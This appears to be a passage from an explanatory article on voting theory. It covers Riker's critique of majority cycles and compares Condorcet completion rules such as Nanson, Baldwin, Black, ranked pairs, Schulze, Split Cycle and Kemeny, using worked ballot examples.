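In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued from these results that the outcome of a vote cannot be read as the will of the people. Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, as plurality voting and the Borda count did with Red and Purple. When majorities form a cycle, the outcome depends on who arranged the agenda or introduced a new option at the right moment. Usually nobody can tell from the result whether this has happened, so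 Riker thought that even outcomes with genuine majority support were suspect. He thought elections could still let citizens remove their rulers.

Riker supported the argument with historical examples. In 1958 he had already claimed to find a cycle in the US House of Representatives, among amendments to an agricultural spending bill for 1953. He reported another in the House votes of 1846 on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. Legislators vote yes or no on one proposal at a time instead of ranking them, so he had to infer their preferences from speeches, party ties and other votes.

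In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases and argued that the supposed cycles came from mistaken assumptions about what the legislators wanted. He also argued that cycles are rare because people's preferences are far more alike than under impartial culture, and that with such preferences most reasonable voting rules pick the same winner. Other defenders of democracy have added that public discussion makes cycles less likely by leading people to see an issue in the same terms. Critics find little firm evidence that discussion has this effect, and think Mackie overstated his case against Riker.

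The rarity of cycles is strong evidence against the claim that majority will is generally meaningless. It is a weaker answer to Riker's point about hidden manipulation, because even if most outcomes are sound, we may not be able to identify the exceptions. But that difficulty arises largely from votes that don't reveal people's rankings. When voters rank every candidate on a fixed list, anyone can check the pairwise table for a cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, then in a plain sense the majority, as expressed on the ballots, prefers that candidate to each of the others. Doubts remain about whether the ballots are sincere and who decided which candidates could stand.

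Some theorists deny that a cycle would be a disaster. Barbaro and Kurella cite the argument, associated with political scientist Nicholas Miller, that cycles can protect minorities from a tyranny of the majority. If a stable majority coalition prefers one programme to every alternative, its opponents can expect to lose year after year. In a cycle, some other majority could always overturn the current outcome, so today's losers have a reason to keep taking part. This defence is stronger for a legislature, which can return to a question, than for an election to a single office, which has to produce a winner right away.

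## Run-off procedures for breaking a cycle

A Condorcet method needs a completion rule for elections in which no candidate beats all the others. One large family of these rules removes one or more candidates and counts the same ballots again without them. The 100 ballots below have no Condorcet winner, and each of the three candidates wins under at least one rule of this kind:

| | 29 voters | 11 voters | 27 voters | 11 voters | 22 voters |
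|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

A beats B 51 to 49, B beats C 56 to 44, and C beats A 60 to 40. Each candidate loses to only one other, so removing a candidate hands the election to the one they would have beaten. Without A, nobody is left who can beat B. Without B, C wins, and without C, A wins. Everything depends on who goes out first, and there are several ways to judge which candidate is weakest:

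| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Last places | 49 | 22 | 29 |
| Borda score (2, 1 and 0 points) | 91 | 105 | 104 |

B has the fewest first choices but also the fewest last places. A has the most of both and gets the lowest Borda score.

### Removing candidates with low Borda scores

Edward Nanson, professor of mathematics at the University of Melbourne, presented his rule to the Royal Society of Victoria in October 1882. Nanson, in an extract printed in *Parliamentary boundaries (Ireland)*, starts from a "fundamental condition", that no voting method should be able to go against the wishes of the majority. The Borda count fails this test, because it can defeat a Condorcet winner. Nanson kept Borda's points but used them only to decide who goes out. He described the rule for three candidates under the heading *Method Proposed* and extended it to any number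 in *Cases of More than Three Candidates*:

1. On each ballot, give each candidate one point for every remaining candidate ranked lower.
2. Remove every candidate whose total is at or below the average.
3. If more than one candidate is left, repeat the count as if only they had stood.

The 100 ballots give a total of 300 points, so the average for the three candidates is 100. Only A scores below the average, so A is eliminated. In the second count, B beats C 56 to 44 and wins.

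This procedure never removes a Condorcet winner, who gets more than half the points in every comparison and so scores above the average. This candidate still beats everyone left in each later round, so the same argument applies until nobody else remains.

Nanson also proved that his winner always comes from what is now called the Smith set. Suppose v voters rank n candidates, and take any group of k candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. Two members share v points whenever they are compared, so a member's k − 1 comparisons inside the group bring in v(k − 1)/2 points on average. Every member also gets more than v/2 points against each of the n − k outsiders. The group's average is therefore higher than

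v(k − 1)/2 + v(n − k)/2 = v(n − 1)/2

which is the average for all candidates. At least one member must be above it and survive. The same is true in every later round, so the last survivor belongs to the group. Nanson held that once the winner comes from the smallest such group, nobody can show the result to be wrong.

John Smith, after whom the Smith set is named, showed in 1973 that among rules that eliminate candidates by awarding points for places on the ballot, only Borda's points guarantee that a Condorcet winner survives (cited in Goto and Nakada, *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, 2026). If only first places earn points, for example, a Condorcet winner can be eliminated first, as Purple was under instant-runoff voting. Goto and Nakada find that a rule based on Borda scores can safely remove everyone at or below the average at once, as Nanson's does, but nobody above it, because any candidate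 above the average might be the Condorcet winner.

A slower version removes only the candidate with the lowest score in each round. It also protects a Condorcet winner, whose score is above the average and so can't be the lowest. In *A Modification of Proposed Method*, Nanson mentions that the Trinity College Dialectic Society already used this version. It is now named after Joseph Baldwin, who helped to draft it into the election rules of the University of Melbourne. On the 100 ballots it gives the same result as Nanson's rule, because A is eliminated with 91 points and B then beats C.

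Nanson removed candidates in batches to save work, expecting to halve the field each time, so that eight candidates would take about three counts. Baldwin (1926), in *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election*, explains that this was no longer necessary because his scrutineers first entered all the ballots in a pairwise table. They could then remove a candidate in a few minutes by covering one row and one column and adding up the remaining numbers. Filling in the table took much longer. At the university's elections in December 1925, about 12 people spent some 13 hours on 1,550 ballots with six candidates and 688 with nine, though a third of that time went on opening envelopes and checking names. Baldwin thought the method was practical by hand for up to ten candidates.

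Baldwin also insisted that this was not a system of awarding marks. The ballot only shows which candidate in each pair a voter prefers, and the totals affect the result only when no candidate has a majority over each of the others. Foley and Maskin, who call the rule total vote runoff, make this explicit by stopping the count as soon as one candidate beats all the others remaining. Stopping early never changes the winner, because that candidate would survive the later rounds anyway.

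Nanson's and Baldwin's rules can still disagree, but *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that with three candidates they can differ only in how they handle ties. In a cycle of three, a candidate is above the average exactly when their victory is larger than their defeat. If no two majorities are equal, the candidate with the narrowest defeat is always above the average, and the candidate who inflicted that defeat is always below it. Nanson's rule therefore removes the second candidate, and the first wins because no one else beats them. The rule thus overrides the smallest of the three majorities, as minimax does.

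Baldwin's rule sometimes overrides a larger majority than Nanson's rule does. Suppose A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 10. A and B both score below the average, so Nanson's rule removes them together and elects C, whose defeat is the narrowest. Baldwin's rule removes only A, who is furthest below, and then elects B, who beats C. Nanson pointed out such disagreements and counted them against removing candidates one at a time. Later writers often confused the two rules. Niou (1987), in *A note on Nanson's rule*, found that much of the literature had misstated Nanson's rule in ways that could change the winner.

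### Falling back on the Borda winner

Black's rule, which Duncan Black published in 1958, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise elects the candidate with the highest Borda score. It is easy to explain, has no elimination rounds, and needs at most one further calculation after the pairwise count.

Black's, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules all elect B on the 100 ballots, but under Black's rule B leads C by only one point, 105 to 104. If one of B's 27 supporters ranked C first and B second instead, C would lead 105 to 104 and win under Black's rule. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules would still elect B, because they would use the scores only to eliminate A, and B would then beat C 55 to 45.

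A more serious weakness appears with five or more candidates, when Black's rule can elect somebody from outside the Smith set. Suppose A, B and C beat one another in a circle by two votes each, all three beat D and E by two votes, and D beats E by 20. D's large win over E gives D the highest Borda score, so Black's rule elects D even though a majority prefers each of A, B and C to D. Nanson's rule never elects a candidate from outside the Smith set. In this example, it eliminates E first because only E scores below the average. Without the 20-vote win over E, D falls below the average and is eliminated in the second round, having lost to each of the remaining candidates.

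### Combining the pairwise count with instant-runoff voting

Several rules use first choices instead of Borda scores to decide who is weakest. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, compares four:

- **Benham's rule** looks for a candidate who beats all the others still in the count. If there is none, it removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and looks again. Chris Benham suggested it to Green-Armytage, who knew of no academic paper describing it.
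- **Tideman's alternative method**, from a 2006 book by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, removes everyone outside the Smith set and then the candidate with the fewest first choices. It works out the Smith set again from those who are left and repeats both steps until one candidate remains.
- **Instant runoff inside the Smith set** removes everyone outside the Smith set once and then runs an ordinary instant-runoff count. Douglas Woodall listed it in 1997.
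- **Woodall's rule**, from 2003, runs an instant-runoff count with all the candidates and elects the member of the Smith set who lasts longest.

All four procedures elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Benham's rule finds this candidate before eliminating anyone. The other three let only a member of the Smith set win, and when there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the set's only member.

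On the 100 ballots, the Smith set contains all three candidates. B is eliminated first, with 27 first choices, and C then beats A 60 to 40. B's 51 second choices have no effect, because second choices count only on ballots whose first choice has already been eliminated. Plain instant-runoff voting also elects C. With three candidates in a cycle, these rules always elect the same winner as instant-runoff voting, because the Smith set excludes nobody and the first elimination settles the result.

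With a fourth candidate they can differ from one another. One of Green-Armytage's examples has 15 voters:

| | 6 voters | 5 voters | 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | D | B | C |
| Second choice | A | C | A |
| Third choice | B | A | B |
| Fourth choice | C | D | D |

A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D 9 to 6. Nobody ranks A first, so Benham's rule eliminates A, after which B beats both C and D. Woodall's rule also elects B. The other two rules start by eliminating everyone outside the Smith set, which here means D. Six voters rank D first and A second, so A inherits their ballots. C is then eliminated with four votes, and A beats B 10 to 5. A hopeless candidate's decision to stand can therefore change the winner under Benham's and Woodall's rules, but not under the other two.

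Checking for a Condorcet winner after each removal can also change the result. In another of Green-Armytage's examples, A loses only to D, whom nobody ranks first. Once D is removed, A beats everyone left, so Benham's rule and Tideman's both elect A. The other two continue the instant runoff and remove A next, because A has the fewest first choices. Green-Armytage expects all four to agree in the vast majority of elections. He recommends them partly because they were unusually resistant to strategic voting, including burying, in his simulations.

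Dodgson had already objected to judging candidates by first choices when majorities form a cycle. His 1876 pamphlet *A Method of Taking Votes* gives an example with 15 voters and four candidates. Candidate d beats a and b by 11 to 4 each and loses to c by 8 to 7. If one voter who preferred c to d switched, d would be the Condorcet winner. But d has only three first choices, fewer than anyone else, so d is eliminated first and a eventually wins, although a majority prefers c to a and a larger majority prefers d to a. All four hybrid rules also elect a, since every candidate is in the Smith set. Dodgson thought that d clearly ought to win. Black's rule elects d, who has the highest Borda score. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules leave d against c in the last round, and c wins.

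### Bottom-two runoff

Rob LeGrand proposed a smaller change to instant-runoff voting in 2002, and Jan Kok named it bottom-two runoff in 2005, according to Electowiki's *Bottom-Two-Runoff IRV*. Each round compares the two candidates with the fewest first choices head-to-head and removes the loser. The loser's ballots then pass to their next choices. This repeats until one candidate remains.

A Condorcet winner may well be among the bottom two, as Purple was, but it wins the comparison and stays in. The rule is therefore a Condorcet method, even though nobody has to check for a Condorcet winner or fill in the whole pairwise table. Only another member of the Smith set can eliminate a member, and the last member left beats every other remaining candidate, so the winner always comes from that set.

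Bristow Johnson (2023) recommends bottom-two runoff for public elections and supplies wording for a law. He argues that instant-runoff voting failed in Burlington, Vermont, because of how it tallies the ballots, not because the ballots were ranked. Bottom-two runoff keeps the same ballots and rounds of elimination.

The result of bottom-two runoff in a cycle is harder to defend. On the 100 ballots, the bottom two are B and C. B beats C, so C is eliminated, and A then beats B 51 to 49. Yet A has the most last places, the lowest Borda score and the heaviest defeat. In any three-candidate cycle, the candidate with the most first choices skips the first round and then wins the final. This is because the other two meet in the first round, and in a cycle the one who would lose to the leader beats the one who would defeat the leader. With three candidates, bottom-two runoff therefore elects the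 Condorcet winner if there is one and the plurality winner if there isn't.

### Removing the candidate with the least varied support

Maskin and Robinette (2024), in *Election Methods and Strategic Voting*, developed a rule for electorates whose preferences are nearly single-peaked. As Foley and Maskin describe it, the rule gives each candidate a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, counting only rankings cast by at least 5 percent of voters. If there is no Condorcet winner, the rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest score or, if several tie for lowest, the one among them with the fewest first choices. The process repeats until one candidate beats all the others remaining.

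The idea is that supporters of a centrist can reasonably rank either side second, while nearly all supporters of a candidate at one end will put the centrist second. In Alaska's 2022 special election, 14 percent of voters ranked Begich first and Palin second, 8 percent ranked him first and Peltola second, and 6 percent ranked only him. That gives him a diversity score of 3. Palin and Peltola score 2 each, because some of their supporters ranked nobody else and fewer than 5 percent of voters ranked one of them first and the other second. Begich was the Condorcet winner, so the scores would not have been needed on these ballots. They are meant to protect such a candidate if a rival's supporters create a cycle by burying. Maskin and Robinette chose the 5 percent cut-off to suit data from Alaska and Maine.

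On the 100 ballots, A and C each come first in two rankings, but all 27 of B's supporters rank C second. B therefore has a diversity score of 1 and is eliminated, and C wins. The reasoning behind the score doesn't fit this electorate well. If the candidates stood on a line, nobody would rank the middle one last. B has the fewest last places, 22, so the line that best fits these ballots has B in the middle, and the rule eliminates the candidate it was meant to protect. Even that line doesn't fit 22 percent of voters, compared with 4.5 percent in Alaska, so this electorate is much further from single-peaked.

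Because of the cut-off, a single ballot can also change the winner. Suppose five of B's supporters rank A second instead of C, and seven of the 11 voters who rank A, C, B switch to A, B, C. B now has a diversity score of 2. A's score falls to 1, because only 4 percent of voters still rank A, C, B. So A is eliminated and B wins. If one more voter had ranked A, C, B, that ranking would have reached 5 percent, all three candidates would have had a score of 2, and B would have been eliminated for having the fewest first choices. C would then have won.

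### When extra support makes a candidate lose

A voting rule is monotonic if moving the winner higher on some ballots, without changing anything else, never makes that candidate lose. *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (2012) notes that the Borda count has this property, but that instant-runoff voting and the rules of Nanson and Baldwin lack it. The elimination rules can fail because raising the winner lowers another candidate, which can change who is eliminated first and therefore whom the winner faces later.

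B wins the 100-ballot election under Baldwin's rule, but would lose if 14 of the 22 voters who rank the candidates C, B, A moved B, their true second choice, to first place. B's score would rise from 105 to 119, and C's would fall from 104 to 90, just below A's 91. Baldwin's rule would then eliminate C instead of A. C is the only candidate who can beat A, so A would win, beating B 51 to 49.

Something similar happens to C under the four hybrid rules. Suppose three of the voters who rank A, B, C and all 11 who rank A, C, B move C to first place and keep A ahead of B. A now has 26 first choices, one fewer than B, so A is eliminated instead of B. B then beats C 53 to 47, and C loses the election because it gained 14 first choices. Maskin and Robinette's rule gives the same result. A and B now each come first in only one ranking, and A is eliminated because it has fewer first choices. Green-Armytage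 gives an example of the opposite effect, in which two voters move B down from first place and B wins as a result.

With three candidates, Nanson's rule avoids the problem apart from ties, because it elects the candidate with the narrowest defeat, and extra support can't make that defeat worse or another candidate's defeat smaller. With four candidates it can fail:

| | 5 voters | 5 voters | 2 voters | 1 voter | 1 voter |
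|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Z | Y | X | X | X |
| Second choice | W | W | Y | Y | W |
| Third choice | X | X | W | Z | Y |
| Fourth choice | Y | Z | Z | W | Z |

The scores are W 24, X 22, Y 22 and Z 16, with an average of 21, so Z is eliminated. In the second count, W has 16 points and X and Y have 13 each. The average is 14, so W wins. If the voter in the last column moves W above X, X drops to 21 points in the first count, which is no longer above the average, and is eliminated together with Z. Y then beats W 8 to 6. In the original count, X's presence had kept Y's second-round score below the average.

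Bottom-two runoff is also monotonic with three candidates but not with four. Suppose A beats B and D, B beats D, C beats A and B, and D beats C. If C and D have the fewest first choices, D eliminates C and A wins. But if enough of B's supporters move A to first place, B can replace C in the bottom two. B then eliminates D, the only candidate who beats C, so C wins. Black's rule is monotonic for any number of candidates, because raising its winner cannot turn anyone else into a Condorcet winner or increase anyone else's Borda score.

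A Condorcet winner who gains support still wins every comparison, so in a Condorcet method extra support can hurt only a candidate who was not already the Condorcet winner. Plain instant-runoff voting doesn't guarantee this, and extra support can hurt a candidate even in elections that have a Condorcet winner.

### Voting again

Dodgson's own answer to a persistent cycle was to elect nobody, but only after the electors had tried to resolve it. He wrote his pamphlet for electors who could meet and talk. If their written rankings form a cycle, they strike out any candidate who loses to every candidate in the cycle and debate the rest. The chairman announces how many changes of preference each candidate needs to beat every other, and anyone may then revise their ranking. If the cycle remains when nobody wants to make further changes, there is no election. Dodgson also wanted "no election" to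 appear on the ballot from the start, ranked like a candidate, since a voter might prefer a vacancy to some candidates but not to others.

His main argument was legal. The ordinance governing the election gave the post to the candidate with the most votes. In a cycle, the winner has lost to another candidate head-to-head, and any elector who had not agreed to the method beforehand could appeal on that ground. This argument is weaker where election law already specifies a rule for breaking cycles.

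For the 100 ballots, the chairman would announce that A needs 11 changes, C needs seven and B needs two. In a committee of 100, two people may well change their minds after a debate, and B would win with a majority over each rival. In a city with 100,000 voters and the same percentages, more than 1,000 people would have to change their minds for B to win. A second public ballot would also be expensive, would probably draw a different set of voters, and could produce another cycle while the office stayed empty.

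## Procedures that use the pairwise results alone

Another family of completion rules eliminates nobody. These rules take the majorities in the pairwise table and decide which of them should count. The 100 ballots that divided the run-off rules contain three majorities:

| Majority | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 60–40 | 20 |
| B over C | 56–44 | 12 |
| A over B | 51–49 | 2 |

*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) lists many Condorcet methods that need only the margin of each head-to-head contest, which is the winner's votes minus the loser's. Methods that combine a Condorcet rule with instant-runoff voting also need the voters' first choices.

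### Counting wins, or finding the mildest defeat

Copeland's rule, from 1951, gives each candidate one point for every rival they beat and subtracts one for every rival who beats them. The highest score wins. The rule matches Llull's thirteenth-century method except in how it treats tied comparisons. On the 100 ballots, every candidate has one win and one defeat, so all three tie at zero. Adding voters rarely breaks such ties, because the rule ignores the size of each majority. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) points out that three candidates who form a cycle and beat everyone else always tie for first place. Copeland's rule is easy to explain, but it often fails to pick a single winner in the elections that need a completion rule.

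Minimax, which Simpson proposed in 1969 and Kramer in 1977, uses the sizes of the majorities. A candidate x's worst defeat is the largest value of p(y, x) − p(x, y) over all rivals y, and the candidate with the smallest worst defeat wins. Here A's worst defeat is by 20 votes, C's is by 12 and B's is by 2, so B wins. One argument for minimax, given on the free ranked-poll website CIVS, is that it elects the candidate who needs the fewest extra ballots to become the Condorcet winner. B would need 3 more first-place votes, C would need 13 and A would need 21.

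Because minimax looks at only one defeat per candidate, it can elect a Condorcet loser:

| | 16 voters | 16 voters | 16 voters | 18 voters | 18 voters | 18 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | D | D | D | A | B | C |
| Second choice | A | B | C | B | C | A |
| Third choice | B | C | A | C | A | B |
| Fourth choice | C | A | B | D | D | D |

D loses to every rival by 54 to 48. But A, B and C beat one another in a circle by 68 to 34, so each of them has a worse defeat than D, and D wins.

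*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) collects three objections to minimax, and this election illustrates all three. John Smith objected that the winner can come from outside the Smith set, which here consists of A, B and C. Nicolaus Tideman objected that similar candidates can hurt one another. A, B and C are next to one another on every ballot, and if only one of them had run, that candidate would have beaten D. Donald Saari objected that minimax can elect the same candidate when every voter's ranking is reversed. If that happened here, D would beat everyone 54 to 48 and win again, so minimax would pick D as both the best and the worst candidate.

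One argument for minimax is that D needs only seven more ballots to beat every other candidate, while each of the others needs 35. But 54 of the 102 voters rank all three of the others above D, and those voters lose only because they disagree about which of the three is best.

### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

Two rules from the end of the twentieth century keep the idea of overriding weak majorities but consider how the majorities fit together. Tideman published ranked pairs in 1987:

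1. List the majorities from largest to smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock in each majority, unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked in. In that case, skip it.
3. Elect the candidate whom no locked majority puts below anyone else.

On the 100 ballots, the rule locks in C over A and then B over C. It skips A over B because that would complete a cycle. The final order is B, C, A.

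Markus Schulze proposed his method in 1997. It compares chains of majorities, such as B over C and C over A, which lead from B to A. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. A candidate wins if their strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. B's chain to A has strength 12, and A's majority over B has strength 2. B's majority over C has strength 12, and C's chain back through A has strength 2, so B wins.

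With three candidates and no equal majorities, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all override the smallest majority in a cycle, so they always agree. They can part when there are four. Schulze's first example has 21 voters:

| | 8 voters | 4 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | C | D | D | B |
| Second choice | C | D | B | C | A |
| Third choice | D | B | A | B | D |
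| Fourth choice | B | A | C | A | C |

Ranked pairs deals with the six majorities in this order:

| Majority | Votes | Margin | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over B | 19–2 | 17 | locks it in |
| C over B | 15–6 | 9 | locks it in |
| A over C | 14–7 | 7 | locks it in |
| B over A | 13–8 | 5 | skips it, since A is above C and C above B |
| C over D | 12–9 | 3 | locks it in |
| D over A | 11–10 | 1 | skips it, since A is above C and C above D |

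The final order is A, C, D, B, so A wins. Schulze's method compares these chains:

| Strongest chain | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| from B | 5 | – | 5 | 3 |
| from C | 5 | 9 | – | 3 |
| from D | 5 | 17 | 5 | – |

D's chain to A runs through B and has strength 5, while A's chain to D runs through C and has strength 3. D also has the stronger chain against B and C, so D wins.

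Ranked pairs and Schulze's method disagree because they treat B's majority over A differently. Ranked pairs discards it because it conflicts with two larger majorities, while Schulze's method still counts it as a link in a chain of majorities from D. Minimax also elects D, because D's only defeat is by three votes. Copeland's rule leaves C and D tied with two wins each.

Both winners can answer the rivals who beat them. If B's supporters complain that a majority prefers B to A, A's supporters can point to the larger majorities for A over C and C over B. If C's supporters complain that a majority prefers C to D, D's supporters can point to the larger majorities for D over B, B over A, and A over C. There seems to be no decisive reason to prefer one answer to the other.

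Schulze considers closeness to minimax an advantage of his method. He simulated a million random elections for each number of candidates, and his method agreed with minimax more than 90 percent of the time for every number. Ranked pairs agreed with Schulze's method and with minimax less and less often as candidates were added. Closeness to minimax matters only to somebody who finds the idea behind minimax attractive, and most of the decline for ranked pairs occurs with more candidates than a typical election has.

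A small change to ranked pairs can also produce Schulze's winner. Jobst Heitzig's river method, the subject of *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025), goes down the same list but locks in at most one defeat for each candidate. In the 21-voter election, the method locks in B's defeat by D first, so it skips B's defeat by C. Without that defeat, B's majority over A doesn't complete a cycle, so the method locks it in and D wins.

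### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit's rule, Split Cycle, declines to choose between A and D. It has two steps:

1. In every cycle, mark the majority with the smallest margin.
2. Discard all the marked majorities. Anyone who loses by a remaining majority is out.

On the 100 ballots, the rule discards A over B and elects B. The 21-voter election has three cycles. The rule marks B over A in the cycle of A over C, C over B and B over A. It marks D over A in the cycle of A over C, C over D and D over A. In the longest cycle, A over C, C over D, D over B and B over A, it marks C over D. Discarding these three majorities leaves only majorities against B and C, so A and D tie.

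At least one candidate is always left undefeated. If every candidate had lost by a remaining majority, tracing the defeats back from loser to winner would eventually reach the same candidate twice, so the remaining majorities would contain a cycle. That is impossible because the rule has already discarded the smallest majority in every cycle.

Split Cycle is based on the principle that a candidate should be excluded only by someone who beats them directly. Ranked pairs excludes D in favour of A although 11 of the 21 voters prefer D to A. Holliday and Pacuit think such a result would be difficult to explain to the loser's supporters. They also want to prevent a kind of spoiler effect. If a candidate would win without some newcomer, and a majority prefers them to the newcomer, they should still be among the winners after the newcomer joins. Split Cycle guarantees this, but ranked pairs and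 Schulze's method don't.

Split Cycle produces more ties than ranked pairs or Schulze's method, because every winner under either of those methods is also a Split Cycle winner, and Split Cycle may have others too. Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with seven candidates. In more than half of those where Schulze's method narrowed the field further than Split Cycle did, it had excluded a candidate because of a newcomer whom a majority liked less than that candidate. For ranked pairs, with six or seven candidates, the figure was about 85 percent. Much of the two methods' extra decisiveness therefore comes from the effect Holliday and Pacuit want to avoid.

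A public office still needs one holder, so Holliday and Pacuit suggest drawing lots or holding a run-off between the tied candidates. If the 21 voters kept their preferences, D would win the run-off by 11 to 10.

### Condorcet's own proposal and Kemeny's rule

In his 1785 essay, Condorcet described how to resolve a cycle in two ways. In the introduction, he advised taking the majorities in order, beginning with the largest, and stopping as soon as they produce a result. Later, he advised dropping the smallest majorities one after another until the rest are consistent. Both procedures elect B on the 100 ballots.

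With four candidates, Condorcet's instructions do not always produce a single winner. In the 21-voter election, the three largest majorities put D above B, C above B and A above C. They leave both A and D unbeaten, and the next majority, B over A, contradicts them. Dropping the smallest majorities first removes D over A, C over D and B over A, which leaves the same three majorities and the same two unbeaten candidates. Ranked pairs can be seen as completing the advice in the introduction by skipping a contradictory majority and continuing to the next one.

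Peyton Young, an economist and mathematician, offered a different reading in 1988. Condorcet treated voters like members of a jury, who give fallible opinions on a question with a right answer. Suppose there is a true ranking of the candidates, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability q, which is greater than one half, and independently of all other judgements. For any possible ranking R, let K(R) be the number of pairwise votes that agree with it:

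K(R) = the sum of p(x, y) over all pairs in which R places x above y

If T is the total number of pairwise votes, the probability of getting exactly these votes when R is the true ranking is

q^K(R) × (1 − q)^(T − K(R))

Since q is larger than 1 − q, this probability rises with K(R), so the most likely true ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. John Kemeny had proposed choosing this ranking in 1959, for a different reason. Kemeny's rule elects the candidate ranked first in it.

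The 100 ballots contain 300 pairwise votes. The six possible rankings agree with this many of them:

| B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 155 | 153 | 147 | 145 | 135 |

The top ranking is B, C, A, with a sum of 56 (B over C) + 60 (C over A) + 49 (B over A) = 165. B wins, because with three candidates Kemeny's rule also overrides the smallest majority. The runner-up's sum is ten votes lower, so the top ranking is (q/(1 − q))^10 times as likely. That ratio is about 58 if voters are right 60 percent of the time, but only 1.5 if they are right 51 percent of the time.

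In the 21-voter election, the ranking A, C, D, B agrees with 78 of the 126 pairwise votes and C, D, B, A agrees with 77, so Kemeny's rule elects A by one vote. But the candidate at the top of the most likely ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. Young showed that if q is only slightly above one half, the candidate most likely to be best is the Borda winner, which here is D, with 39 points to C's 34 and A's 32. So even someone who accepts Condorcet's model must decide whether to elect the top of the most likely ranking or the candidate most likely to be best.

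There are good reasons to doubt the model. Voters, unlike jurors deciding whether a defendant did it, may disagree because they want different things. If a town is choosing between a candidate who would build a road and one who would protect a park, there may be no true ranking to discover. Voters who follow the same news also make the same mistakes, and it is easier to judge between a good candidate and a terrible one than between two good ones. The assumption that one voter's judgements are independent of each other is less of a problem, because Kemeny's rule also finds the most likely reference ranking in the Mallows model, where each voter submits a complete ranking.

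Kemeny looked for the ranking closest overall to the voters' rankings, counting one unit of distance whenever a voter orders a pair of candidates the other way. His own argument for this method doesn't assume that a true ranking exists. The result is a compromise among the voters, which suits an ordinary election better than a judgment about which ranking is correct.

A rule named after Charles Dodgson also counts changes, but to the ballots themselves. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates to become the Condorcet winner. On the 100 ballots, that is B, who needs two swaps. The pairwise table isn't always enough to work out this number. For example, if every voter who preferred A to B had ranked C between them, lifting B above A would take two swaps on each of those ballots. Later writers, not Dodgson, turned such counts into a rule.

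### BallotRank

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them. The method uses an imaginary token that, at each step, either stays with its current candidate or moves to one who beat them, with larger margins making a move more likely. A candidate's score is the share of time the token spends with them in the long run, and the highest score wins. A Condorcet winner scores 100%, because nobody beats them and so the token can never leave.

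The probability that the token stays with a candidate is w/(w + l), where w is the candidate's total margin of victory as a share of all the candidates' margins of victory, and l is the candidate's total margin of defeat. On the 100 ballots, the token stays with B 15 percent of the time, with C 4.7 percent and with A 0.3 percent. The scores are 0.364 for B, 0.325 for C and 0.311 for A.

B wins again. In a three-candidate cycle, BallotRank elects the candidate whose margin of victory is largest in proportion to their margin of defeat, who is not always the candidate with the narrowest defeat. If A beats B by 10 votes, B beats C by 12 and C beats A by 30, BallotRank elects C, while minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Kemeny's rule all elect B.

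Todd and Volić regard such disagreements as an advantage because their rule uses more of the information in the table, but that alone doesn't make a result better. In this example, C benefits under BallotRank from a large victory over A, and it is not obvious why that should outweigh C's larger defeat. Todd and Volić also offer a version in which the token sometimes jumps to a random candidate. This version ranks everyone even when there is a Condorcet winner, but it no longer guarantees that the Condorcet winner comes first.

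### Margins or winning votes

The descriptions above use the margin to measure a majority. Another common measure is winning votes, the number of voters on the winning side. If every voter ranks every candidate, the choice of measure makes no difference, because the two sides of each comparison add up to the whole electorate and a majority with more votes also has a larger margin.

Incomplete ballots break this link. Suppose eight of the 29 voters who rank A, B, C on the 100 ballots list only A. The majorities for C over A and A over B stay the same, but B now beats C by only 48 to 44:

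| Majority | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 60–40 | 20 | 60 |
| B over C | 48–44 | 4 | 48 |
| A over B | 51–49 | 2 | 51 |

If majorities are measured by margin, A over B is still the weakest, and B wins. If they are measured by winning votes, B over C is the weakest, and C wins. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all give these results.

One argument for winning votes is that a good rule should overrule as few voters as possible. Electing C overrules the 48 people who prefer B to C, while electing B overrules the 51 who prefer A to B. The argument for margins is that voters who express no preference between two candidates should have the same effect as voters who split evenly between them. Suppose four of the eight had ranked B second and the other four had ranked C second. B would then beat C by 52 to 48, still a margin of 4, and would win the election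 by either measure. Under winning votes, the result therefore changes from B to C when these eight voters express no preference between B and C instead of splitting evenly.

Theorists have not settled on one measure. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) gives incomplete and tied rankings as the main reason the choice matters, and *Stable Voting* (2021) favors margins. Schulze defines his method so that it works with margins, winning votes, or the ratio of votes for to votes against. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) notes that ranked pairs can use margins or ratios. CIVS uses margins for its version of minimax and winning votes for its version of ranked pairs. Election rules that allow incomplete ballots must therefore specify the measure as well as the method.

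### Near-identical candidates, extra support and computing cost

The rules differ in several ways that don't depend on any particular set of ballots:

| | Always elects from the Smith set | Independent of clones | Monotonic | Computation with many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | yes | no | yes | fast |
| Minimax | no | no | yes | fast |
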